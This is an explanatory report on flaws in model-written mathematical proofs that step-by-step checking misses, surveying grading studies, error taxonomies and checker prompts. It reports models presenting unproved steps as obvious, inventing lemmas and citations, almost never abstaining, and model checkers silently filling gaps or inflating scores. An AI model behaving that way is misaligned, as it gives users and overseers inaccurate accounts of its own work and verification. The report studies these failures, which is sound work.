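# Errors in model-written mathematics that step-by-step checking misses

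## What is step-by-step checking, and how can a flaw get past it?

In step-by-step checking, a checker decides whether each step of a mathematical argument is sound, one at a time, and accepts the argument if it rejects none of them. The alternative, whole-argument reading, judges the structure, the coverage of cases, the dependencies between claims and the final statement together. Both methods are now also used on the long proofs that language models write in ordinary mathematical prose. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) report in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that human checking of such proofs is slow and expensive, so other language models now do a growing share of it.

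An argument can pass a step-by-step check and still be wrong. To see how, we need to be fairly precise about what a step is and what makes one sound.

### Proofs, steps and warrants

*Proof as a cluster concept in mathematical practice* (Weber, 2015) gives logicians' strict definition of a proof as a sequence of sentences that starts from axioms and ends with the theorem, with each new sentence inferred by fixed rules. It also reports the standard objection that few proofs in mathematical journals look like this. *Rigour and proof*, a paper in the philosophy of mathematics, goes further and argues that mathematics has no single notion of proof, only a working standard of rigour. Mathematicians leave things out, and how much they may leave out depends on the reader.

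In ordinary mathematical prose, a step is one stated move from what the argument already has to a new claim. The warrant is the reason the claim follows, and it is often unstated. If a needed warrant is missing, the argument has a gap, even if the claim is true.

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, takes apart the textbook proof that √2 is irrational. Suppose √2 = a/b, where a and b are integers with no common factor. Squaring and multiplying out gives a² = 2b², so a² is even; thus a is even. The claim of that last step is "a is even". The step draws on two statements from the proof itself: a² is even, and a is an integer (which nobody bothers to repeat). Its warrant is a fact from outside the proof, that an integer with an even square is even. Sun's general condition has the same parts. A step with claim c is valid if

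Γ, Σ, T ⊢ c

where Γ holds statements from the proof that are still in force, Σ holds non-trivial facts from outside it, T holds routine background such as arithmetic, and ⊢ means "together entail". Everything in Γ, Σ and T must itself be correct.

With almost the same wording, the proof also seems to show that √4, which is 2, is irrational. Suppose √4 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 4b², so a² is divisible by 4, and thus a is divisible by 4. Writing a = 4k gives b² = 4k², so b is divisible by 4 as well, which is a contradiction. The proof fails because the warrant, that a number is divisible by 4 whenever its square is, is now false: 2² is divisible by 4, but 2 is not.

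Some lines in a proof are not claims. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean, a proof assistant (a program that mechanically checks proofs in a formal language). The tool separates assertions, which derive something new, from declarations, which introduce a variable, state the goal or make an assumption. A declaration needs no proof, but an assumption has a scope, the stretch of the argument in which it is in force. In the proof that √2 is irrational, everything between "suppose √2 = a/b" and the contradiction holds only under that supposition, so later steps cannot use "a is even" as a fact. Similarly, Sun notes that in a proof by cases, the assumption that opens a case lapses when the case closes, along with any lemma that relied on it.

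A conclusion can be true without having been proved. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid, since cancelling the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of model-written competition solutions with an expert label on every step. Under its grading standard, a step of the form "X follows from Y" earns no credit if Y lacks support, even when X is true.

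### Who or what does the checking

When the checker is a person, they must judge both whether each new assertion follows legitimately from earlier statements and whether the overall framework, such as direct proof or proof by contradiction, is legitimate, according to research that Weber (2008) reviews. Checking a single line cannot settle the second question. Mathematicians also do not always read line by line. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, found that they also read in modules or rely on the authority of colleagues who have read the proof.

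A process reward model is a program trained to score each step of a solution. The user picks a threshold, and steps that score below it are rejected. Pandit and colleagues point out that the score estimates whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, usually a short one, rather than whether the step itself is correct. An incorrect step can therefore score well if it could still lead to the right answer.

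A generative critic is a language model that writes its judgement in words. What it looks for depends largely on its instructions. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives the critic a model-written proof as numbered steps and tells it to find the earliest wrong one. If a step is plausible but under-justified, the critic must note the gap and judge conservatively. Sun's instructions are stricter. The critic must rewrite each step in finer detail without changing its route, and list the statements it uses under Γ, Σ and T. It accepts the proof only when every step is marked "verified". A step that it can neither complete nor refute stays open, and the critic rejects the proof if progress stalls for five rounds.

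### When sound steps add up to a proof

An argument is valid if every step follows from the premises and earlier results still in force, and the last line is the required statement. This can be shown by induction on the lines of the proof. The first line is true whenever the premises and any assumption in force are true. Each later line follows from lines with this property, so it has the property too. The last line is outside every temporary assumption, so it is true whenever the premises are.

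Step-by-step checking is sound in principle, and it would catch even an omission. If a proof treats only even n and then claims a result for every n, that claim is a step that does not follow. If a proof uses its own theorem partway through, that step relies on a result not yet proved. A flaw gets through because the checker did less than the full check at some line, or never looked at what the argument finally concluded. This can happen in six ways, and the first five each correspond to a kind of flaw.

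An unproved claim presented as obvious gets past a checker that supplies the missing justification itself or accepts the claim without one. Naik and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a proof with an incomplete case analysis. The model wrote the core missing justification itself and accepted the proof. They found the same behaviour in every model they examined. One of the instructions they tested in response tells the critic not to fill in gaps. Another asks the critic to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needed repair. Translating a proof into a formal language does not automatically prevent this problem, because the translator can make the repair. In twelve cases, LeanSide's translation component corrected a student's small slip, such as a missing transpose, because the Lean statement would not compile otherwise.

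A checker that looks only at what is written misses an omitted case, because the proof has no line about that case to reject. Pandit and colleagues give an example from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claude Sonnet 4 had to cover every number α that is not an even integer. It wrote α as an integer m plus a remainder β, then treated only odd m with β at least 2/3. The human annotators noticed that the case of even m with β between 0 and 1/3 was missing. Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight ByteDance model used as the critic, marked the step correct.

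A circular argument passes when the checker does not trace what each claim depends on. Line 9 may follow from line 8, and line 8 from line 5, while line 5 uses the theorem being proved without saying so. Labels such as "as we know" make this kind of error easier to miss. LeanSide once accepted a student's incorrect step because it had classified the step as a repetition of a known fact, and it does not verify such repetitions.

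A checker misses an error spread over several steps when it doesn't notice that a meaning or condition has changed between them. For example, a proof may establish an inequality for positive x and then use it three lines later, where x may be negative. Each line looks fine on its own. On a 2023 shortlist problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro established an equality at a single input and then stated it in general. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the generalization without comment.

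A checker misses invalid reasoning that ends in a correct answer when it does not compare what the argument has shown with what the question asks. If the question asks for the largest value of a quantity, and a solution tries five values and reports the biggest, the reported number may be right, but the argument has shown only that it is larger than the other four. The comparison matters even when every step is sound. Of 137 proof attempts that students submitted to LeanSide, Guo and colleagues found 24 (18%) that were incomplete even though every step was correct, and the tool needs a separate component to test whether the verified steps together prove the theorem. Even with full formalization, a human reader must make a version of this comparison. According to the Lean reference manual, a successful check is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to its intended informal meaning.

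The remaining way a flaw gets through is that the checker examines the flawed step and misjudges it. Naik and colleagues saw GPT-OSS-120B reproduce a proof's invalid combination of inequalities word for word and declare it valid. Such mistakes are more likely when the mathematics is unfamiliar. Sun analyzes a research-level proof by Aletheia, an AI system for mathematical research, that cites a general rule about how the Euler characteristic (a number that topologists assign to a space) multiplies in certain coverings. The proof applies the rule correctly, but the rule is false in that generality, and a checker who does not know the field has little reason to question it.

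The flaws match these routes only loosely. A missing case also leaves the line that says "in all cases" unjustified, which is why GPT-OSS-120B could cover up the gap by writing its own justification. Any of the five flaws can also get through because the checker simply makes a mistake.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is passing a flawed step or argument, and false rejection is failing a sound one. These terms are clearer than the usual ones, which conflict across papers. Naik and colleagues call an accepted flawed proof a "false negative", as does Sun, while many papers use "false positive" for a solution with a correct answer and invalid reasoning, the kind of solution a careless checker accepts.

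Raw accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a checker when most steps are sound. If 90 of 100 steps are sound and 10 are flawed, a checker that accepts everything scores 90%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of sound steps accepted and the share of flawed steps rejected, here 100% and 0%, so the same checker scores 50%, no better than random guessing. A checker that rejects 8 of the 10 flawed steps and 9 of the 90 sound ones has slightly lower raw accuracy (89%) but much higher balanced accuracy (85%).

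Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a critic's mistakes are mostly accepting flawed steps or rejecting sound ones. Pandit and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two shares, which falls towards zero if either share does. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the weaker critics in their tests, had a balanced accuracy of 54.3% on single steps and a harmonic mean of 18.4%. Together, these imply that it accepted about 98% of the sound steps and caught only about 10% of the flawed ones. In general, weaker critics came closer to marking every step correct.

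A checker's mistakes about single steps also lead to mistakes about whole proofs. If a proof has one flawed step, wrongly accepting that step is enough to pass the proof. The chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof grows with its length. A checker that wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, would reject about 45% of sound proofs with thirty steps. A strict checker can therefore be very accurate on individual steps and still reject many long, correct proofs.

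Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies count flaws the same way, and often they don't. Pandit and colleagues label a step incorrect if it contains a mistake or follows from an earlier one, so one early mistake can make many later steps count as incorrect. A study that records only the earliest error counts that mistake once. Naik and colleagues judge whole proofs, and where proofs in their data are marked out of seven, their main results treat anything below full marks as incorrect.

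## How often do model-written proofs contain these flaws?

Several groups have graded model-written proofs and sorted the errors, but none discussed here used the five flaws as categories. Their categories overlap with the five enough to give a rough ordering. Unproved claims are at or near the top of most lists, missing cases are less common, and circular arguments seem rarer still. None of the main studies has a category for errors spread over several steps, so we can't tell from their counts how common such errors are.

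### How many proofs are flawed at all

In early 2025, nearly every olympiad proof by a language model was flawed. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave eleven models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model attempted each problem four times, for a total of 264 solutions. The four graders had each been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each solution out of seven. The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions was perfect.

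*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) was a larger study. It used 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023 and five models, including OpenAI's o1 and the original DeepSeek-R1. Each of the seven evaluators had won a national-level olympiad medal or had a relevant PhD, finished or in progress. They judged 3.8% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions fully correct, the highest share for any model, and none of o1-mini's or Gemini 2.0's. Some of the failed solutions ended in the right answer.

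Models did better on easier problems. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 proof problems from junior high school to undergraduate level and had ten models attempt each problem once. The main grader was a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the ten models tested. Its acceptance rate ranged from 14% to 59.5%, depending on which model wrote the proofs. Across all ten models, that works out to 1,418 rejections in 2,000 proofs.

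The figures for 2026 models are much better, even on harder mathematics. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, maintain a private set of research-level questions that mathematicians write in their own fields. There are now 77, and the authors have added newer models since the first release. The person who wrote a question grades the answers from 0 to 3, without knowing which model wrote which, and marks the kinds of error in each. In the current version GPT-5.4 gives a complete solution to 49% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 to 32%. (Where a model has no human grade on a question, a statistical model estimates the score.)

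*ComBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 fell short of full credit in 174 of 400 proof samples (43.5%) on olympiad-level combinatorics. University coursework seems to be easier for the best models. *QEDBench* (2026), which draws on more than 1,000 hours of human evaluation, reports an average score of 0.91 for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs.

On hard problems, the best models have gone from failing almost always to failing about half the time, though the problem sets differ too much to draw a trend line. Newer models have come out since, so even the latest of these rates may overstate how often current models fail.

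How often models claim to have solved a problem has changed less. The models that Petrov and colleagues tested almost always did, and the graders noted only two exceptions, both attempts by o3 at problem 2. Schmitt and colleagues still find that models rarely abstain, even on open problems, although users would much prefer an abstention to a convincing wrong proof.

Gaps in proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose are often unmarked, but formal proofs sometimes have comments that mark them. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), most models also tended to write a proof with gaps rather than nothing, but half of DeepSeek-V3's 200 proofs contained a comment with a word such as "skip" or "omit".

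### Unproved claims

Petrov and colleagues asked their graders to record the first piece of incorrect or inadequately explained reasoning in a solution, under one of four headings:

- logic, which covers fallacies and unjustified leaps
- assumption, for unproven or incorrect assumptions
- creativity, for an approach that was wrong from the start
- algebra or arithmetic

Logic errors were the most common. The graders also noted that models often treated crucial steps as trivial and didn't justify them, and that o3-mini did this frequently.

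Logic is also the biggest problem in the research-level answers. Schmitt and colleagues use four error marks: incorrect logic, hallucinated results, calculation errors and conceptual misunderstandings. Question authors marked incorrect logic in 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, and each of the other three errors in well under 20%. The logic mark covers both unfounded assumptions and false implications, so only part of the 40% corresponds to unproved claims. According to the graders' comments, a typical flawed answer contains just one simplifying assumption or incorrect claim, stated with confidence, perhaps as a consequence of a "well-known result". Different models sometimes take the same shortcut, so a user who compares two answers may wrongly think they confirm each other.

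One of Mahdavi and colleagues' categories, "proposal without verification", is closer to the flaw itself. It means proposing a method with no argument that it works, and it was the second most frequent of their six fallacies. In one example, a social network has 2019 users. If A is friends with B and C, who are not friends with each other, a move makes B and C friends and ends A's friendship with both. The task is to prove that some sequence of moves leaves everyone with at most one friend. The model proposed to keep making moves, claiming that one is always available while anyone still has two friends. It gave no real argument for this claim, which is false in general. If three users are friends only with one another, each has two friends, but no move is possible among them.

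"Inventing wrong facts" was the most frequent fallacy in four of the five models and the second most frequent in the other. This is often a separate problem. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited papers that Petrov and colleagues could not find in all four of its attempts at problem 6. But Mahdavi and colleagues also put ordinary false statements in this category. In a problem about n blocks, each weighing at least 1, the model asserted that any two different subset weights must differ by at least 1. Blocks of weight 1 and 1.5 refute that. The model presented an unproved claim as obvious, and the only reason to call it an invented fact is that it turned out to be false.

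In *ComBench*, unproved claims account for anything from a twentieth to nearly half of the failures, depending on how large a gap can still count as a leap. The paper gives one primary reason for each of 2,945 proof samples that fell short of full credit. It labels only 144 of them (4.9%) "unjustified leaps". The largest category, "missing core mechanism", contains 1,213 samples (41.2%) that lack the key idea they need. If such a proof still claims to reach the theorem, it must assert something it has not shown, which is the same defect as an unjustified leap on a larger scale. Unlike the IMProofBench marks, these labels should not be taken as expert judgements.

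### Missing cases and circular arguments

Among these studies, only *ComBench* counts missing cases directly. It lists "incomplete case analysis" as the primary reason in 114 samples, or 3.9%. The true share is probably higher, because a proof with a missing case and a worse error elsewhere is counted under the worse error. Some of the 202 samples listed under "faulty induction" may also omit a case, such as the base case.

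Elsewhere, missing cases mostly appear as overgeneralization. Problem 2 of the 2025 USA olympiad asks for a proof that every polynomial with a certain property has a non-real root. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking assumed that all the roots were real, chose the polynomial with roots 1, 2, …, n, derived a contradiction for that polynomial, and declared the theorem proved. Mahdavi and colleagues call this "proof by example". They found it more often in algebra, combinatorics and number theory than in geometry, and more often in problems that ask for a final answer. Whether it counts as a missing case depends on the definition. A proof that checks only n = 1, 2 and 3 leaves out the other values of n, but it contains no faulty division into cases for a checker to find.

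Model answers to the sample question that Schmitt and colleagues publish include an example of each kind. The question asks for a formula for the number of certain decorated graphs with three edges, as a function of a number g. Claude Opus 4.1 omitted some of the possible graph shapes, a plain example of a missing case. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly computed the values for g = 2, 3 and 4 and concluded that the formula must be quadratic. Those values don't support that conclusion, because any three values fit some polynomial of degree at most two. The real formula is a cubic whose coefficients vary with the remainder of g modulo 6. IMProofBench has no error mark that distinguishes these two mistakes from each other or from other faulty logic.

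Only two of the studies have a separate category for circular arguments. Mahdavi and colleagues found that "begging the question" was less frequent than invented facts and unverified proposals, though it was more common in geometry than in other subjects. Guo, Liu and colleagues found that four of their ten failure modes dominated for every model, and circular reasoning was not one of the four. Neither paper gives the share of each error type in its text, so a more precise comparison would require reading values off bar charts.

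Even these labels are open to dispute. Mahdavi and colleagues' real-life example of begging the question concerns a polynomial P(x, y, z) that three given substitutions leave unchanged. The model showed that the same substitutions leave t = x² + y² + z² − xyz unchanged, and concluded that P must depend only on t. The evaluators called this circular because the conclusion is the statement to be proved. One could just as well call it an unproved claim, because two quantities can be unchanged under the same substitutions without one being a function of the other, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

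### How the categories match the five flaws

The table matches categories to flaws by their published definitions and examples. "In part" means that a category also covers other errors.

| Flaw | Petrov and colleagues | Mahdavi and colleagues | Guo, Liu and colleagues | Schmitt and colleagues | *ComBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved claim presented as obvious | Logic; assumption (both in part) | Proposal without verification; inventing wrong facts (in part) | Vague argument; hidden assumption (in part) | Incorrect logic (in part) | Unjustified leap; missing core mechanism (in part) |
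| Missing case | No category | Proof by example (in part) | Wrong division; boundary neglect; over generalization and incomplete proof (both in part) | No category | Incomplete case analysis; faulty induction (in part) |
| Circular argument | No category | Begging the question | Circular reasoning | No category | No category |
| Error spread over several steps | No category | No category | No category; transformation error comes closest | No category | No category |
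| Right answer, invalid reasoning | No category | Solution by trial and error (in part) | Does not arise, since every task is a proof | No single mark | No category |
| Outside the five | Creativity; algebra or arithmetic | Invented theorems; calculation mistakes | Logic violation; invalid construction | Hallucinated results; calculation; conceptual | Wrong mathematical target; false lemma; format or unscored |

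Calculation slips are not among the five flaws because a checker can find them by redoing one line. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 gave the sum of the fourth powers of the binomial coefficients for n = 7 as 1,894,391, when it is 3,395,016. Invented theorems are also excluded because a checker who looks up the reference can find them.

The row for spread-out errors is empty partly because of how graders label errors. Petrov and colleagues' graders recorded the first bad line, so they had to assign each error to one place. One of their examples of a logic error is a proof by Claude 3.7 that shows something for one index j and later uses it for all of them. Under this report's definitions, that would be an error spread over several steps, because the range of j changes along the way. Guo, Liu and colleagues have a similar category, "transformation error", which means replacing the statement to be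 proved with a weaker or different one, such as showing that the terms of a series tend to zero when the task was to show that the series converges.

Later classifications have the same gap. *LeanPRM* (2026) sorts reasoning errors into ten classes. The six mathematical ones include "missing case or side condition" and "unjustified assumption", but none covers circular or spread-out errors. *QED* (2026) lists seven failure modes on research-level problems. One does involve circular reasoning, which the developers trace to shared context between the model that writes a proof and the model that checks it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) derives four patterns from mathematicians' comments on failed proofs. It examines two of them, fabricated citations and "premise smuggling", in eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are far too few to estimate a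 rate.

### What the counts leave out

These figures include only errors that somebody found, and finding them is hard. First Proof tests AI systems on research problems. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on its team, says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that one lesson of the first round was how difficult the answers were to check. For the second round, the team paid expert graders to assess ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three university-built systems. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, still called the grading "painful" and "thankless", according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

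In the solution about the blocks, the evaluators' published comment mentions only the first error, the false claim that subset weights differ by at least 1. The model then infers that each weight is at most 1 more than the previous one, which reverses the inequality and would invalidate the proof even if the first claim were true. The evaluators also make a mistake in their own write-up, where a made-up example of a calculation error correctly works out 2³ = 8 and then gives the correct bound as 27.

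Graders also disagree about what kind of error an answer contains. Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade 43 of the questions, which gave 144 pairs of judgements. The pairs agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was. The second figure is not much better than chance, since two graders who each ticked the logic box for a random 40% of answers would agree 52% of the time. Some disagreements arose because the second grader did not know that a result the model cited exists, and so failed a sound answer. The people who wrote the questions know their fields better, so their marks are probably more reliable than this test suggests.

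Labels from a model need more caution. Guo, Liu and colleagues compared their judge with human graders on 240 proofs and found close agreement (a correlation of 0.88), but the humans only passed or failed each proof and did not check the error categories. The judge's instructions allowed it to accept an obvious claim if the overall logic was sound, which probably lowered the count of vague arguments. The judge also tended to call a proof incomplete for using a correct but unfamiliar theorem, which probably raised the count of incomplete proofs.

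The rejection rate also depends heavily on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 67.5% of o3's proofs, while ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 rejected 36.5% of the same proofs. Other studies also found that model graders scored proofs too highly. Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini and Claude 3.7 inflated scores by a factor of up to 22, and in *QEDBench* Llama 4 Maverick raised the average score by 0.36.

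The percentages also have different denominators. Schmitt and colleagues' 40% is a share of all responses by one model, while the *ComBench* percentages are shares of failed samples only. Both Mahdavi and colleagues and Guo, Liu and colleagues allowed several labels per proof, so one bad proof can count in several categories. *ComBench* gives only the primary reason for failure, and Petrov and colleagues recorded only the first error, so both leave out any other flaws in the same proof. For example, Petrov and colleagues would not count a circular argument that comes after a skipped step.

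Finally, a flaw can be common without being hard to catch. The two are easy to confuse because published counts leave out the flaws that graders miss. Suppose that 100 proofs contain an unjustified leap and graders notice 90 of them, while 40 contain a circular argument and graders notice 10. Unjustified leaps would appear nine times as common as circular arguments, when they are only two and a half times as common. Circular arguments would also make up 30 of the 40 flaws that graders missed. Measuring how hard a flaw is to catch requires proofs whose flaws are known before anyone checks them.

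## Why does a claim presented as obvious go unchallenged?

Every written proof omits some justifications, and a reader who checks it has to supply them. According to *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023), this is part of verification, and a reader with enough time and background should be able to fill each gap. If neither the reader nor the author can fill one, the proof may fail.

Checkers have to supply reasons that a proof leaves out, and this is also how unproved claims get through. A checker who supplies a bad reason accepts a claim that may be false, and even one who supplies a good reason may not notice that it was missing from the proof.

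The wording of a proof rarely shows which gaps are safe, because an author may write "clearly" at any of three kinds of gap. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) sets out these kinds, which come from a classification by the philosopher Don Fallis. In an enthymematic gap, the author worked through the missing steps and left them out because the intended readers would not need them. In an untraversed gap, the author never tried to verify the missing steps. In an inferential gap, the conclusion does not follow in the way the author had in mind.

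In published mathematics, it is usually safe to trust the author. The same work cites interviews by Andersen, who found that even the gaps in published proofs that no mathematician had ever checked were "quite innocent". A model's "clearly" deserves less trust. For example, o3-mini tends to call essential steps trivial. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*LogicGraph*, 2026) tested models on synthetic logic problems and found that the models often invented intermediate lemmas to force a connection to the required conclusion. Such a lemma appears exactly where the argument needs one, so the result reads like a complete proof.

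### A false claim that resembles a true one

Suppose a proof contains the sentence "f is differentiable and strictly increasing, so clearly f′ is positive everywhere." The function f(x) = x³ is a counterexample. If a < b, then b³ − a³ = (b − a)(a² + ab + b²), and both factors are positive, so f is strictly increasing. But f′(x) = 3x², which is 0 at x = 0.

The claim sounds right because its converse is true. By the mean value theorem, if f′ is positive everywhere on an interval, then f is strictly increasing there. A checker who remembers that the two properties are connected, but not which one implies the other, will accept the claim.

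Trying to prove the claim doesn't necessarily expose the mistake. The natural attempt looks at the quotient

(f(x + h) − f(x)) / h

which is positive for every h ≠ 0, because f is strictly increasing. The derivative f′(x) is the limit of this quotient as h goes to 0, so it seems that f′(x) must be positive too. However, positive numbers can have 0 as their limit. For x³ at 0, the quotient is h², which is positive for every h ≠ 0 and tends to 0. The argument only proves that f′(x) ≥ 0. A checker who writes it out and stops at "positive" has justified a false claim with a false argument.

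The effect of the mistake depends on the rest of the proof. If later steps only need f′ to be non-negative, weakening the claim to that fixes the proof. But if the proof goes on to conclude that the inverse of f is differentiable everywhere, that conclusion is false, since the inverse of x³ is the cube root, which has no derivative at 0.

The claim can also happen to be true of the function in question. Suppose a proof says "f(x) = x³ + x is strictly increasing, so clearly f′ is positive everywhere." A checker who differentiates f will get f′(x) = 3x² + 1, which is always positive, and may accept the step. But the checker has replaced the proof's reason, that f is strictly increasing, with a different one. The original reason still doesn't imply that f′ is positive everywhere.

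Many unproved claims closely resemble a true statement. According to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021), incorrect proofs of the Riemann hypothesis often contain an unwarranted assumption, for example that a property of the zeta function that holds when the real part of s is greater than 1 also holds when the real part is between 1/2 and 1. An elementary example from number theory is "a and b have no common factor and the prime p divides a + b, so p divides b". This fails for a = 1, b = 2 and p = 3, but it is true that if p divides both a + b and a, then p divides b.

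### How model checkers respond to a gap

Naik and colleagues found two failures in models that accepted flawed proofs, and the derivative example can lead to both. A checker may repeat the flawed reasoning by restating "increasing, so the derivative is positive", or it may invent the missing justification by writing out the limit argument.

Their analysis was qualitative, and they don't give counts. It shows that gap filling happens, but not what share of false acceptances it causes.

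Stronger models don't appear to be worse at challenging such claims overall, even though they can fill more gaps themselves. The four smaller models that Naik and colleagues tested accepted flawed proofs more often than the frontier models did, by 13.3 percentage points on average. Ability plausibly has two effects. It helps a checker notice that a claim is false, but it also helps the checker prove a true claim that the author left unproved, and so overlook the gap. These effects can't be separated using the published figures, which combine every kind of error.

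Wu and colleagues checked solutions with Prover9, an automated theorem prover that cannot supply missing premises. A language model translated each step into formal logic, and Prover9 tested whether the step followed from the premises it cited. This method agreed with human experts on 97.6% to 98.8% of steps, depending on which model did the translation. Language models that judged the steps directly agreed on only 77.3% to 87.2%, even though they had reference answers. These figures don't show how many of the direct judges' mistakes came from supplying missing premises.

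The comparison is also easier than checking ordinary mathematics. In a *LogicGraph* problem, the problem statement contains every fact and rule needed for the conclusion, so a step that needs anything else is wrong. An olympiad proof can rely on arithmetic, standard theorems and other facts its readers know, so a checker that didn't allow unstated facts would reject almost every such proof.

### Prompts that make a checker look for gaps

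Naik and colleagues then tested whether better instructions could help GPT-OSS-120B find the errors it had been missing. They took 200 proofs, 140 flawed and 60 correct, from IMO-GradingBench, a set of model-written olympiad proofs marked by humans. The marks don't identify where a proof goes wrong, so the researchers had another model, GPT-5 Mini, label the error in each flawed proof, with a correct proof and the marking rubric for reference.

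Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the search by repeatedly revising a set of prompts. The aim was that for every flawed proof, at least one prompt would lead GPT-OSS-120B to the labelled error. Because a checker can reject a flawed proof for a bad reason, GPT-OSS-120B also compared each critique with the label to see whether they described the same error.

The search produced 12 prompts that together located 137 of the 140 errors. (The paper's introduction says the prompts missed five errors, not three.) The strictest prompt, "Extreme Skeptic", located 108 on its own. It tells the model to presume the proof is wrong and to accept no unjustified claim, however obvious.

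Strictness alone was not enough because the prompts direct the model's attention to different things. "Logic Chain Verifier" has the model identify each claim and its premises, then test whether the claim follows from them. It warns about reversed if-then statements, the mistake in the derivative example. "False Lemma Verifier" has the model look for small counterexamples to every explicitly stated lemma. With this prompt, the model could easily refute the derivative claim if the proof stated it as a lemma, but might overlook it in the middle of a sentence. "Unverified Claim Hunter" tells the model not to accept phrases such as "clearly" as justification. "False Lemma Verifier" and another of the 12 prompts, "Strict Grader", gave different verdicts on 51% of the problems.

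"Proof Repair" uses the model's habit of filling gaps. It tells the model to act as an editor and ask, for each step, what would have to change if the step were wrong. The model still fills gaps, but it must report each repair, and it must reject the original proof if it finds a specific change the proof needs. GPT-OSS-120B had accepted the proof with the incomplete case analysis under a general grading prompt, but rejected it under this one.

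Naik and colleagues describe the prompt as rejecting a proof that needs non-trivial fixes, but the prompt they print accepts a proof only if it needs no repairs at all. Taken literally, the printed prompt would reject a proof for a sign error in one line that the next line silently corrects. If trivial repairs are allowed, the checker has to decide which repairs are trivial, and a capable model may regard a substantial argument as trivial because it can produce the argument easily.

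The result of 137 out of 140 is not a reliable measure of a checker's accuracy. The researchers inspected only 15 of GPT-5 Mini's 140 error labels. Even if all 15 were right, about 24 of the 140 could be wrong at the usual 95% confidence level. The model that did the checking also decided whether its own critiques matched the labels.

The search also tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs that it counted. Claude Code had instructions to write general prompts, but some details look specific to particular problems. "False Lemma Verifier" includes a warning about lemmas that split a tree (a connected graph without loops) by removing an edge, which would be irrelevant to most olympiad proofs. With the same prompts, a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, reported errors in 137 of the 140 proofs, but only 85.4% of those errors (about 117) matched the labels. Qwen3.5-35B reported errors in 90 proofs, of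 which about 76 matched.

Finally, the total counts an error as found if any of the 12 prompts reveals it, but a user doesn't know in advance which prompt's verdict to trust. On the full benchmark, individual prompts led GPT-OSS-120B to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs, and a user who rejected every proof that failed under any prompt would reject at least as many. Still, if the labels are mostly right, GPT-OSS-120B could recognize nearly all of these errors when directed to them, so lack of mathematical knowledge was not the main reason it missed them.

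### When is an omission legitimate?

A checker needs a rule for which gaps it may fill. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), from the group that graded the 2025 USA olympiad proofs, wrote such rules for a later benchmark. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* compares the style of model-written proofs, such as how concise they are, after excluding solutions that are wrong or incomplete. To find those solutions, one prompt has GPT-OSS-120B check the final answer, and another has it check whether the written argument is complete.

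Their completeness rules tolerate a skipped step that follows without much reasoning or manual work. They also tolerate a small computational mistake that is easy to fix, and an edge case that is easy to settle. A solution is incomplete if it:

- calls a step trivial when it is not immediately obvious
- leaves out heavy algebra, even if it outlines the method
- generalizes from a pattern without describing it rigorously or proving the relevant properties
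- cites a theorem that a reader could not readily find online

The rules also require the checker to treat an improper "trivially" as a sign that the model does not know how to prove the step, because the models that wrote the solutions were told not to skip steps. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), an earlier dataset of graded proofs, has a similar rule in its grading prompt. Mathematicians usually take a colleague's "clearly" to suggest that the author has worked out the details. The opposite assumption seems sensible for models, which may well not have worked out the steps they skip.

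Even with these rules, the checker filled in too many missing steps itself. Petrov and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of GPT-5.4 on 200 solutions and found 17 disagreements. They examined these by hand and judged GPT-5.4 right in 13. In 10 of the 13, the completeness check had accepted a solution that omitted an important step. Most of those 10 used a technique that could plausibly have led to a correct proof, which is when a missing step is easiest to fill in. The true number of missed gaps may be higher, because the researchers did not examine solutions that both models accepted.

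Requests for short proofs make such gaps more common. When Petrov and colleagues told models to be more concise, the models sometimes skipped critical steps or asserted them without proof. The share of problems with a correct and complete solution fell by a median of 5.5 percentage points under a mild instruction and 10.9 under a strong one. For the worst-affected model, it fell by 31.7 points. A shorter proof also gives the user fewer steps to check.

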